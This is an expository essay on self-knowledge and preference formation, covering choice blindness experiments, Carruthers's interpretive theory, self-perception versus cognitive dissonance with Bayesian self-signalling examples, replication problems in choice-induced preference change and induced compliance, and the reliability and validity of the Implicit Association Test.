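Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented choice blindness as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's article had failed to inspire. They later moved from faces to opinions that people might be expected to know better. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in a park a survey of 12 moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism.

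The statements on the first page were printed partly on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenter then asked them to turn back, read aloud three of the statements, two of which had been reversed, and explain their ratings. For example, someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now saw her own handwritten rating as agreement that it should be permitted.

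People missed fewer of these swaps than of the swapped faces. They corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, usually assuming they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Still, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Raters who had not seen the ratings estimated them from transcripts of the arguments. Their estimates matched the reversed ratings about as well as they matched ratings that had not been reversed.

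A simple explanation is that the missed swaps involved non-attitudes, answers to questions on which the person has no opinion. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice the swaps, which gives this some support, but people still missed 31% of the swaps where they had originally marked a 1 or a 9. Hall and colleagues reject the explanation partly because it would mean that half the Swedish population had no real view on the most visible moral issues of the day, though that conclusion isn't absurd, even if it may be unwelcome. People can also hold a real view on a hard question and know the opposing arguments well enough to give them when their own survey answers seem to require it.

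Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment in Argentina shortly before the 2015 presidential election. They tested 56 people in person and altered the answers of about 2,500 people online. The online version moved an answer to just across the midpoint, a milder change than a full reversal, and counted the alteration as detected if the person asked to change the answer. The results varied with the importance of the issue. Government supporters were harder to fool about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, and opposition voters were harder to fool about corruption.

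| Experiment | What the researchers swapped | Share of swaps detected |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, in person | Women's faces | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| Johansson and colleagues, earlier tests on a computer | Abstract patterns | 19% |
| Johansson and colleagues, earlier tests on a computer | Women's and men's faces | 32% and 37% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles and current issues | 44% and 50% |
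| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | Political opinions | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Political opinions | 45% |

The online figure includes some people who simply changed their minds, because participants also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered answers. Researchers have since tried similar swaps on people who rate AI answers.

### Noticing a swap without reporting it

A participant who doesn't mention a swap may still have noticed it. Shanks had argued since the 1990s that a test of awareness should detect everything the person knows, for example by making her choose between "swapped" and "not swapped" after every trial. Johansson and colleagues concede that such a test would probably have found more detections, and that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. They defend their method by arguing that people don't watch for card tricks in ordinary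 life. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn how closely people monitor their choices, but it doesn't establish what participants could have reported.

In a 2013 study, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided the participant through a detailed description of how she had chosen. After these interviews, people detected 80% of the swaps. The researchers take this as evidence that people can access their decision processes if they make the right effort. A simpler explanation is that the interview made people go back over the face they had chosen, so they remembered it better. People can notice a swap by remembering which face they chose, even if they don't know why they chose it.

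Some participants in choice blindness experiments may notice a mismatch but not mention it out of politeness. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants were more likely to report a mismatch when given hints that the experimenter was unreliable. Alternatively, people who trust the experimenter may doubt themselves, or a clumsy experimenter may make people more watchful.

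Physical measurements don't depend on what people are willing to say. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that participants' pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported the swap. They conclude that people detect the swaps but hesitate to say so, and they question whether choice blindness is a general phenomenon. The pupil response is good evidence that something in the person reacted to the mismatch, but weaker evidence that the person knew about it, because pupils also widen with surprise and mental effort that people may not be able to identify.

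Rieznik and colleagues found a similar trace in people's confidence. When participants didn't correct an altered answer, their average confidence in it was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale. The researchers call this unconscious detection, but a participant could be less sure of an answer she didn't give without detecting the change. If she mildly favours a policy and the screen shows that she mildly opposes it, she may still hold her original opinion, which could lower her confidence even if she doesn't remember her earlier answer.

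### Carruthers's interpretive theory

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people lack access to the processes that produce their choices, but they accepted that people know a good deal about their own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans. The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), arguing that people have to interpret themselves even to find out what they believe, want or have decided.

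1. People attribute thoughts to others with a mental faculty for mind-reading, which infers what someone thinks from what she says and does.
2. They use the same faculty to attribute thoughts to themselves.
3. This faculty receives only sensory information. In a person's own case, that includes her behaviour and circumstances, and also her inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings.
4. Beliefs, decisions and most other attitudes are not themselves sensory, so the faculty can't detect them directly.
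5. Therefore people know their own attitudes by interpreting sensory evidence about themselves.

Carruthers argues that nobody notices this interpretation because it is fast and unconscious, and because the mind-reading faculty works on the simplifying assumption that minds know themselves directly. When the careful spender hears herself think "I really should save", she takes the sentence to be her decision. Carruthers thinks it is only evidence of a decision, which she could be misreading.

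The second premise is the most disputed. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in 2003 that people have a separate mechanism for monitoring their own current beliefs and desires, and that they fall back on mind-reading only when they need to explain their behaviour. Their theory easily accounts for the stocking study, because the shoppers were explaining their behaviour. Carruthers objects that a theory with two routes to self-knowledge needs to specify when people use each one, and that people who confabulate can't tell from the inside that they are interpreting. If interpretation can feel exactly like direct knowledge, that feeling isn't evidence for or against a second route. A better test would be to find people who are bad at reading other minds but good at knowing their own, and researchers disagree about whether autism provides such cases.

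Russell Hurlburt's work challenges the third and fourth premises. He gives people a beeper that goes off at random moments and asks what was in their minds just before the sound. Some report a definite thought, such as wondering whether a friend will drive, without any words or images. If they are right, people can know what they were thinking without sensory evidence of it. Carruthers replies that they infer the thought from what they were doing and looking at when the beeper went off. He may be right, but this reply makes the theory hard to refute, because people are almost always doing and looking at something.

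Choice blindness fits Carruthers's account well. A participant holding a photograph she apparently chose has strong evidence about what she prefers, and she interprets it. But she would behave the same way if she had direct access to a weak preference and trusted the photograph more than her memory. Even if Carruthers is right, people can interpret themselves accurately. The careful spender has heard years of her own inner speech and felt her dread of the credit card bill, so she has far more evidence about herself than someone who has only her receipts.

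### Preferences, reasons and predictions

The spender's report about the table could be wrong about what she prefers, why she prefers it or what she will do next time. The experiments provide much more evidence about some of these possible errors than others.

The evidence counts most against people's reports of why they chose something. People miss the influence of order, position and other features of the setting, and they sometimes cite features that their chosen option didn't have. Their reports are more reliable when the real cause is obvious and plausible. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a person dislikes a stranger who has just hit her, and she correctly says why. An anchor on a menu is neither an obvious nor a plausible reason for enjoying a view, so it is the kind of cause a person would leave out of her explanation.

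There is less evidence against people's reports of what they prefer than against their reports of why. Choice blindness experiments mostly show that people lose track of which option they picked or which answer they gave, especially when they didn't care much. An older experiment by Goethals and Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, shows the same problem over a longer period. High school students discussed school busing for racial integration with a well-prepared student secretly working for the researchers, and most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked them to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check, these students remembered having been against busing all along. They could report their current view but not the one they had held a week or two earlier. Accepting a swapped choice can also change what someone chooses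 later, which makes it even harder to tell which report was mistaken.

People's predictions of their own behaviour can fail for the same reason as their explanations of it. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants denied that the others had affected them, and people who only heard about the experiments predicted that they would not be affected either. In the face experiment, 84% of the participants who had missed every swap said that they would notice such a trick. Both situations are unusual, so people have little past behaviour to go on. The Argentine voters were predicting how they would vote, which is more familiar. None of the 56 people interviewed in person changed their minds about their vote after the experimenters altered their answers and told them that their opinions favoured the other candidate.

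## How seeing oneself act changes what one wants

If people work out what they want partly by watching what they do, then an action can change what they want even if it came about by chance, under pressure or through an experimenter's trick. The psychologist Daryl Bem built a theory on this idea in 1967, using "self-perception" to mean inferring one's own attitudes from one's behaviour and its circumstances, as an observer would. In Bem's example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread answers that he must, because he is always eating it.

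Bem attached two conditions. People infer their attitudes from their behaviour only to the extent that their internal cues are weak, ambiguous or hard to interpret, so a man who feels sick at the smell of brown bread doesn't need to consider how often he eats it to know he dislikes it. People also allow for the circumstances, so eating brown bread is poor evidence of liking it if the local shop sells nothing else.

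### The one-dollar lie

Bem offered his theory as an alternative to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict with each other or with their actions, and change their attitudes to relieve it. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students a tedious task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. The students paid $1 later rated the task more favourably than those paid $20, who still thought it was boring. On Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but students who lied for $1 felt uncomfortable about it and could feel better by deciding that the task was quite interesting.

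Bem thought the result could be explained without discomfort. In his account, the student remembers praising the task, sees that a dollar can't explain it, and concludes that he must have meant what he said. Self-perception theory grew largely out of the controversy over this reinterpretation (Wegner and Finstuen, 1977). Bem played other people a recording of a man praising the task and told them how much the man had earned. Those told he had earned $1 thought he had enjoyed it more. Their guesses fit the theory, but they don't prove that the students also reached their ratings by inference, since discomfort could have produced the same ratings.

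The two theories make different predictions in other situations.

| Situation | Cognitive dissonance | Self-perception |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no earlier attitude | No change, because nothing conflicts with the act | Change, because the act is the best evidence she has |
| Something reminds her of her earlier attitude | More change, because the conflict is more vivid | Less change, because her internal cues are stronger |
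| She believes that a pill is making her tense | Less change, because she blames the pill for her discomfort | No difference, because tension plays no part |

Greenwald (1975) set out the two theories' opposite predictions about reminders, but argued that no experiment could settle the dispute. This is plausible because both theories are flexible. Nobody measures how strong a person's internal cues are before reminding her of them, so supporters of either theory can explain away a result that doesn't fit.

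A 1974 experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper looked more decisive. Students took a placebo and then wrote essays against their own views. Among those who had freely chosen to write, students who expected the pill to make them tense didn't change their attitudes, and students who expected it to relax them changed the most. Self-perception theory doesn't explain this. Three years later, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that self-perception theory and dissonance theory apply to different situations. Their results favoured self-perception when the essay defended a position the student already found acceptable, and dissonance when it defended one the student rejected.

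### What a donation should tell the donor

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she is a generous person. She believes that generous people give to a street collector with probability 0.8, and that other people give with probability 0.4 because it is awkward to refuse. A collector asks her, and she gives. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, tells her what to believe now:

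P(generous, given that she gave) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

If she underestimates the social pressure and thinks that people who aren't generous give with probability 0.1, the same donation raises her probability that she is generous to 0.89. People often make this mistake about others, attributing their behaviour to character and overlooking the situation.

Both of Bem's conditions appear in the formula. A person's internal cues set the starting probability. If a woman is 95% sure that she is not generous, giving raises her estimate that she is generous only from 0.05 to about 0.10. The circumstances set the other two figures, which are the chances that generous people and other people would act as she did. If 98% of generous people and 95% of others would sign a harmless petition, signing it should raise a signer's estimate that she is generous only from 0.50 to 0.51.

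So far, her generosity has been a fixed fact that she is trying to discover. But her belief could also affect what she does. Suppose she would give 80% of the time if she were sure she was generous, 40% if she were sure she wasn't, and somewhere in between, in proportion to her belief, if she were unsure. Suppose too that she still underrates the pressure.

| What has happened | Her belief that she is generous | Chance that she gives next time |
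|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| One donation | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Two donations | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| One refusal | 0.18 | 0.47 |

After two donations, she correctly thinks of herself as someone who gives four times out of five. Her self-model has become accurate by producing the behaviour it predicts. If she had been out of coins on the first day and refused, she would have started to become someone who gives less than half the time. Her error about the pressure also makes the generous outcome more likely, because each donation multiplies her odds of being generous by eight, while each refusal divides them by only four and a half.

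With the right figures for the pressure, a donation doubles her odds and a refusal divides them by three. Given her record so far, her chance of giving on each occasion is then exactly what it would be if a coin toss had settled her character at the start. A crowd of people like her would therefore leave the same record of donations as a crowd in which half had always been generous. In both crowds, about half would end up giving 80% of the time and the rest 40%. An observer could tell the crowds apart only by interfering, for instance by getting some people to give when they would have refused and watching what they did next.

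### Acting for the sake of the evidence

If the careful spender knows that her actions will affect how she sees herself, she has a reason to choose them partly for that effect. Economists call this self-signalling. In a model that Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec published in 2003, an action brings ordinary utility from its results and "diagnostic utility" from what it reveals about the person's character. The careful spender may buy own-brand pasta partly as proof that she is thrifty. If so, an observer who used that purchase to estimate how much she values 60 cents would get too high a figure.

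A donation is weaker evidence of generosity to a donor who knows she gave partly to feel generous. Suppose the wish to feel generous raises the chance of giving from 0.8 to 0.9 among generous people and from 0.4 to 0.7 among others. If the donor starts out thinking she is as likely to be generous as not, and allows for this wish, donating raises her probability that she is generous from 0.5 to 0.56. If she ignores the wish, it rises to 0.67. Bodner and Prelec considered both people who take their own actions at face value and people who discount them.

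In several papers from 2004 onwards, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole used imperfect memory to explain why people send signals to themselves. People remember what they did better than what they felt or why they did it, so they later use their actions as evidence. This gives a dieter a reason to resist one slice of cake, since eating it would set a precedent. It can also make payment backfire. If a reward leads 75% of ungenerous people to give, a donation raises the donor's belief that she is generous only to 0.52, and she loses one of her reasons for giving.

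In these models, people change their minds because they have learned something. In Yang's *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, they instead change their beliefs to feel better about what they have already done. For example, a worker takes a job in a chemical plant during a downturn. He initially thinks the chemical he handles is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. The job is worth +2 to him if the chemical is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, so its expected value is −1, which is still better than unemployment at −4. When the economy recovers, he can leave for something worth 0, and on his original beliefs he should. But if he has convinced himself that the chance of poison is below one third, the job looks better than leaving, and he stays.

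Yang assumes that the worker chooses a belief by weighing his desire for his past decision to look good, which has strength θ, against his dislike of moving far from his original belief. If we simplify by counting only the first period's payoffs, this multiplies his odds that the chemical is poisonous by exp(−6θ). When θ is 0.2, his probability falls from 50% to 23%, although he has learned nothing new about the chemical.

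Yang argues that this fits the classic experiments better than learning does. Nearly everyone in those experiments complies with the experimenter, so a forgetful but rational person would learn very little from having complied. As with the petition, learning could explain a large change of attitude only if people badly underrated the pressure on them.

### Choosing between two equal options

For half a century, much of the evidence that choices change preferences came from the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate them all again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives.

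In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this result would appear even if nobody's preferences ever changed. Suppose someone's real liking for two posters is 6.6 and 7.4 out of 10. Her ratings vary a little each time, and at first she gives both posters a 7. She will probably then choose the one she really likes better, revealing a difference that the first ratings didn't show. When she rates them again, her ratings will average about 6.6 and 7.4, so the posters will seem to have moved 0.8 points apart.

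Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with preferences that never changed. The simulated ratings of the chosen and rejected items still spread apart clearly after hard choices, and hardly at all after easy ones. When both items were attractive, most of the movement came from the rejected item's rating falling, and when both were unattractive, most came from the chosen item's rating rising. Dissonance theory predicts all these patterns, and researchers had taken them as support for it.

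To address this problem, Chen and Risen added a control group who rated the items twice before choosing. A choice can't affect ratings that came before it, so any spreading in this group is an artefact. The group did show spreading, and in the first experiment the usual order produced no more of it than the control did. In a second experiment, which made the choice more meaningful, the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.06).

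Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the problem adequately and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, most of which used the old method, had found 0.61. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact and found an effect of about 0.4. Choosing therefore probably changes preferences, but by less than textbooks used to claim.

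### Choices that people only think they made

Another way to avoid the artefact is to ensure that the choice can't reflect a preference. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to be seen consciously, and asked them to use intuition to pick the one they preferred. But only nonsense letters appeared, and the experimenters decided afterwards which destination each person had "chosen". Participants then liked that destination more than before. When a computer openly made the choice for them, their ratings didn't change.

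Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, used the same trick with computer-generated faces. Twenty people who believed they had picked the face they preferred rated it higher afterwards and rated the other face about the same. Another twenty, who had to pick the face they did not prefer, did not change their ratings of either face. Bem's theory would predict that people lower their rating of a face they seem to have picked as the worse one. Nakamura and Kawabata suggest that paying attention to a face may make people like it more, which could have cancelled out such a drop.

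Picking the rounder face had no effect either, which makes sense, since choosing a face for its roundness isn't evidence of liking it. But preferences did change when the researchers told participants that their choices had been random. This is a problem for the view that people infer their preferences rationally, because a random choice isn't evidence of liking either. Participants may have formed an impression of the face and kept it after losing the reason for it.

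Not every blind-choice experiment finds an effect. Miyagi, Miyatani and Nakao (2017), in *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, showed landscape photographs to 44 students and found no significant difference between chosen and rejected pictures (p = 0.62). With that many participants, a real effect of 0.26 standard deviations would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time, so this null result is weak evidence against an effect of that size. Small samples are also a reason for caution about the positive results from groups of twenty.

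Choice blindness experiments, in which people explain a choice they didn't make, allow a similar test. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), 32 people in Singapore chose the more attractive face from each of 20 pairs. They explained ten of the choices in writing, and in five of those the computer showed them the face they had rejected. About six minutes later they rated every face separately, and 25 rated the faces again online about two weeks later. The schedule of swaps didn't depend on what people chose, so Chen and Risen's artefact should affect all three kinds of trial equally.

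| Kind of trial | Lead of the chosen face after minutes | Lead after about two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Choice explained, no swap | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Choice explained after a swap | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The leads are in standard deviations of each person's ratings. Explaining a real choice strengthened the preference for the chosen face, and explaining a swapped one weakened it. But after a swap, people on average still preferred the face they had originally chosen. The share of pairs in which they rated the rejected face higher rose from about 15% to 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two weeks later, the three kinds of trial were indistinguishable.

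Petter Johansson's group, which devised the choice blindness method, reported a stronger effect in 2014. When participants chose between the same faces a second time, they picked the face they had originally rejected more often if a swap had led them to believe they had chosen it. Taya and colleagues point out that participants in that experiment always rated the supposedly chosen face first, so someone in a hurry could have given the first face a higher number, and this could have carried over into later ratings.

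Changes in political opinions may last longer. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers that people had given to a political survey. A week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. Opinions moved considerably more among people who had also given arguments for those answers, and a second experiment found the same pattern. Part of the change may therefore be ordinary persuasion, with people convinced by reasons they had just come up with.

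### Writing an essay against one's own view

The most popular test of dissonance theory was adapted from the one-dollar lie experiment. In the induced-compliance paradigm, participants write an essay for a position they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and instructs the others to write. Both dissonance and self-perception theory predict that the first group will move further towards the essay's position, because they can't attribute what they wrote to outside pressure.

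Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had found a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, with ten people per condition. In the replication, participants reminded that they were free to choose ended up with about the same attitudes as those who simply followed instructions. But both groups were less opposed to the essay's position than people who had written about a neutral topic.

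The replication's analysis included more than 1,200 people per condition, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations. Earlier meta-analyses had put the average effect at between 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists about a hundred earlier experiments, most with between 8 and 25 people per condition. None was preregistered, meaning that the researchers hadn't publicly committed to an analysis plan. The list includes the pill experiment that counted heavily against Bem, which had 70 people in seven conditions.

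Defenders of the theory replied that the replication had failed to remove the low-choice group's sense of choice. On average, participants in that group rated their freedom at the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because modern consent forms stress that taking part is voluntary. Sleegers and colleagues agree that this is a reason for caution, but they found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group felt even freer and the researchers still reported support for the theory.

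Another group reanalysed the data and found that people who felt freer had changed their attitudes more after arguing against their own view. This correlation could have other explanations, such as that people with strong opinions both feel less free when writing against them and are less likely to change them. The replication team also stress that they tested one procedure and have not refuted dissonance theory.

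The failure is as much a problem for Bem as for Festinger, because an essay that someone chose to write should be better evidence of her attitude than one she was told to write. The difference from the neutral essay is easier to explain by persuasion, since people who spend several minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find some of them convincing, whether or not they had a choice.

### Small requests and labels

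Salespeople have long used the foot-in-the-door technique of asking for something small before something larger. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had a volunteer ask Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their gardens. Fewer than one in five agreed. Among people who had accepted a three-inch sign with a similar message two weeks earlier, 76% agreed. Nearly half agreed among those who had instead signed a petition to "keep America beautiful", though it had nothing to do with driving and came from a different organisation.

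In *Cached Selves*, an essay for the rationality forum LessWrong, Salamon and Rayhawk tell this story as a warning. They argue that people build a self-image from what they remember saying and doing, and then act in keeping with it. They also describe an experiment where Freedman told boys aged seven to nine not to play with an attractive toy robot, using either a severe threat or a mild one. Later, when another adult said they could play with it, most of the boys who had heard the severe threat did, and most of those who had heard the mild one left it alone. The experiment is a useful addition to the other studies because Freedman measured what the boys did and not only what they said.

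The essay's suggestions include avoiding petitions and treating anything one did for a dollar as if one had done it at gunpoint. According to a note added in 2021, most of the research on priming, a related effect the essay discusses, has probably failed to replicate. The note still calls the advice useful, but tells readers not to believe it on the basis of the studies cited.

Later research on the foot in the door found much smaller effects than Freedman and Fraser had. In a 1983 meta-analysis, Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a weak average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or one in the wrong direction. A year later, James Dillard and colleagues put the correlation between the first request and later agreement at less than 0.2 even in favourable conditions. Jerry Burger's 1999 review found that the technique works better if people actually carry out the first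 request and if someone then calls them helpful. It can backfire if the same person makes the second request immediately. A change in self-image could explain why carrying out the request and being called helpful increase the effect, but irritation at a pushy stranger seems a better explanation for the backfiring.

Burger's finding about helpfulness suggests that people can also pick up a self-image from what others call them. In 1973 Robert Kraut had a collector tell some donors that they were generous and some people who refused that they were uncharitable. When a different charity came to the door later, the labelled donors gave more than other donors, and the labelled refusers gave less than other refusers. For the woman with the 0.5 probability, such a remark is extra evidence. If she thinks a collector is twice as likely to call her generous if she is than if she isn't, the compliment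 raises her probability of being generous from 0.67 to 0.80. But if the collector knows only that she has just given, the compliment adds no information, and by raising her estimate she counts the same donation twice.

Advertisements can work as labels too. In 2016 Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Reczek showed people advertisements and told some of them that an advertiser had chosen the advertisement based on their browsing history. People who believed this about an advertisement for a "green" product came to see themselves as more concerned about the environment, and became more interested in buying the product and more willing to support an environmental charity. The effect appeared only when the label was plausibly connected to the person's past behaviour. Like the collector's compliment, an advertisement based only on someone's browsing gives her no new evidence about herself.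 An AI system that learns a user's preferences and shows her the result could change those preferences in the same way.

### How large, how lasting and for which preferences

In the better-controlled experiments, a single choice seems to move ratings by about a quarter to two fifths of a standard deviation. That is enough to decide between options a person likes almost equally, but seldom enough to reverse a clear preference. The classic demonstrations found much larger effects, but they came from small studies or used a method that makes ratings of the chosen and rejected options move apart even when preferences haven't changed.

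How long the change lasts is less certain. Some studies reported that it persisted for a week with smells and almost three years with holiday destinations, and that it occurred even in people with amnesia who couldn't remember choosing. Most of this evidence came from the old free-choice method, which produces spreading even when the choice comes last, so the spreading doesn't depend on remembering a choice. The study of holiday destinations included a control group of the kind Chen and Risen recommend. According to Izuma and Murayama, the study found a difference from the control group on the first day but didn't report a significant difference three years later.

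One study of real elections suggests that a choice can have longer-lasting effects. In 2009 Sendhil Mullainathan and Ebonya Washington compared young Americans who were just old enough to vote in a presidential election with others who were just too young. Two years after the election, the eligible group held more polarised opinions of the president. Voting may have committed them to their candidate, although people who expect to vote may also follow the campaign more closely. Outside the laboratory, an action can also lead to further actions that confirm it, as with the donor. The experiments on faces and posters gave people no chance to build up such a record.

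As Bem thought, the effect is probably strongest when people have the least other evidence about what they want. In 1981 Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin used a questionnaire to remind people of either environmentally friendly or unfriendly things they had done. People with vague views about the environment then described themselves accordingly, while those with well-defined views were hardly affected. The careful spender has bought own-brand pasta for years, so one expensive jar is unlikely to change how she thinks of herself. If she has never been to the seaside, what she does on her first evening there could have more effect on the kind of holidaymaker she becomes.

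## Implicit bias and behaviour that people disavow

A hiring manager sincerely believes that employers should treat applicants of every race equally. Without telling him, his company has him rate the same 100 applications twice, some months apart, with different names on them. He rates them 7.0 out of 10 on average under names that sound white and 6.5 under names that sound Black, and he would be dismayed to learn this.

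Many psychologists would attribute the half point to implicit bias, a tendency to respond differently to different social groups. Researchers measure this tendency indirectly, and it may conflict with the person's stated views. A program that used the manager's ratings to learn what he wants would have to treat the half point as either one of his goals or a mistake.

### What audit studies establish

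The manager is invented, but there is strong evidence that employers behave this way. In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for a detail such as the name, and count the replies. In the early 2000s Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got a callback 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with Black-sounding names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies and found a gap of about two percentage points between the two groups. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies lost by applicants with Black-sounding names.

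Researchers in audit studies assign the names at random, so the names must have caused the gaps. Some names also suggest social class, so race may not be the whole explanation. The studies record employers' decisions but not the reasons for them. One employer may dislike Black applicants and know it. Another may expect his customers to dislike them, guess at an applicant's skills from a stereotype, or skim the application and go with a first impression.

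*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes an early experiment in which white Princeton students interviewed white and Black applicants who were secretly working for the researchers. The interviewers treated the two groups differently, and this changed how the applicants responded. The article counts this as a measurement of implicit bias. The experiment measured unequal treatment, but the claim that a hidden attitude caused it needs separate evidence, most of which has come from one test over the past 25 years.

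### How the Implicit Association Test works

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. According to Ratliff and Smith (2024), in *The Implicit Association Test*, people have completed more than forty million of them on the website of Project Implicit, a research and education organisation. The person taking the test sorts words and pictures as fast as she can with two keys. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard version, which has seven blocks. In a test about race they could run like this:

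1. She sorts faces, pressing the left key for white faces and the right key for Black faces.
2. She sorts words, pressing left for pleasant words and right for unpleasant ones.
3. In blocks 3 and 4, faces and words alternate. White faces and pleasant words share the left key, and Black faces and unpleasant words share the right.
4. In block 5 she sorts only faces again, with the sides switched.
5. In blocks 6 and 7, faces and words alternate again, but now Black faces share a key with pleasant words and white faces with unpleasant ones.

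The score, called D, compares her speed in the two combined tasks:

D = (average time when Black and pleasant share a key − average time when white and pleasant share a key) / standard deviation of her times across both tasks

If she takes 850 milliseconds on average in one task and 700 in the other, with a standard deviation of 300, her D is 0.5. Project Implicit has traditionally called this score a moderate automatic preference for white people. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from looking more biased just because they are slow at everything. Researchers calculate D separately for the shorter and the longer blocks and average the two. They discard any response that takes more than ten seconds, and exclude anyone who answers in under 300 milliseconds more than a tenth of the time, because those people are just hitting keys.

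The test relies on the idea that people sort two categories more easily with the same key if they already associate them in memory. A score of zero is supposed to mean no preference, but critics led by Hart Blanton argued in 2015 that the true neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher. If so, the test overstates the share of people who prefer white people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues defend zero as the neutral point with data from 36 studies, in which the results from sets of three related tests fit a pattern that their theory predicts only if zero is neutral.

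The word "implicit" is used in different ways. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, describe attitudes "of which the actor may lack awareness", whereas the 2021 guidelines use "implicit" to mean only that the measurement is indirect. The narrower meaning is safer. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their own results on tests about five social groups. Predictions and scores typically correlated above 0.5, even though the scores corresponded poorly to the attitudes people stated. So the manager might correctly predict that he would be slower to pair Black faces with pleasant words, but he could still be unaware that the same association affects his ratings, since people often don't know what causes their judgements.

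### How much one score reveals about one person

When people take the same IAT twice, their two scores correlate at 0.50 on average, across 58 studies. If scores follow a bell curve, a third of the people who score above the median the first time will score below it the second. The test is more consistent within a single sitting, at 0.80 across 257 studies. Greenwald and colleagues infer that about half of the variation in scores reflects something stable about people, and that a further part reflects a real but temporary state that has passed by the next test.

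They conclude that one score is not accurate enough to diagnose a person, and compare it to a single blood pressure reading. Averaging repeated measurements helps in both cases. In one study, averages of eight tests spread over two years had a reliability of 0.89, which matches the standard formula's prediction for eight tests that each have a reliability of 0.50.

Cummins and Hussey (2026) are harsher in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*. They argue that after 25 years implicit measures still can't diagnose an individual's attitudes, and that psychologists haven't even worked out how precise the measures are for a single person. The manager's company would learn little about him by giving him the test once.

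### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Even a reliable score would be of little use if it were unrelated to how people treat each other. In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 122 research reports, and its results favoured the test, especially on race. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues analysed studies of race and ethnicity and found weaker correlations between scores and behaviour. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues covered 217 reports with about 36,000 participants and found a still lower average correlation.

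| Meta-analysis | Average correlation of IAT scores with behaviour and judgements | How self-reports did |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues (2009), all topics | 0.27 | Better (0.36) |
| Greenwald and colleagues (2009), Black–white relations | 0.24 | Worse (0.12) |
| Oswald and colleagues (2013) | 0.15 for race, 0.12 for ethnicity | About as well |
| Kurdi and colleagues (2019) | About 0.10 | About as well |

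Part of the disagreement is about which results to count. Greenwald and his co-authors objected that Oswald's team had included results where there was no theoretical reason to expect a correlation. Kurdi's team found that results varied widely between studies, and that correlations tended to be higher in better-designed studies.

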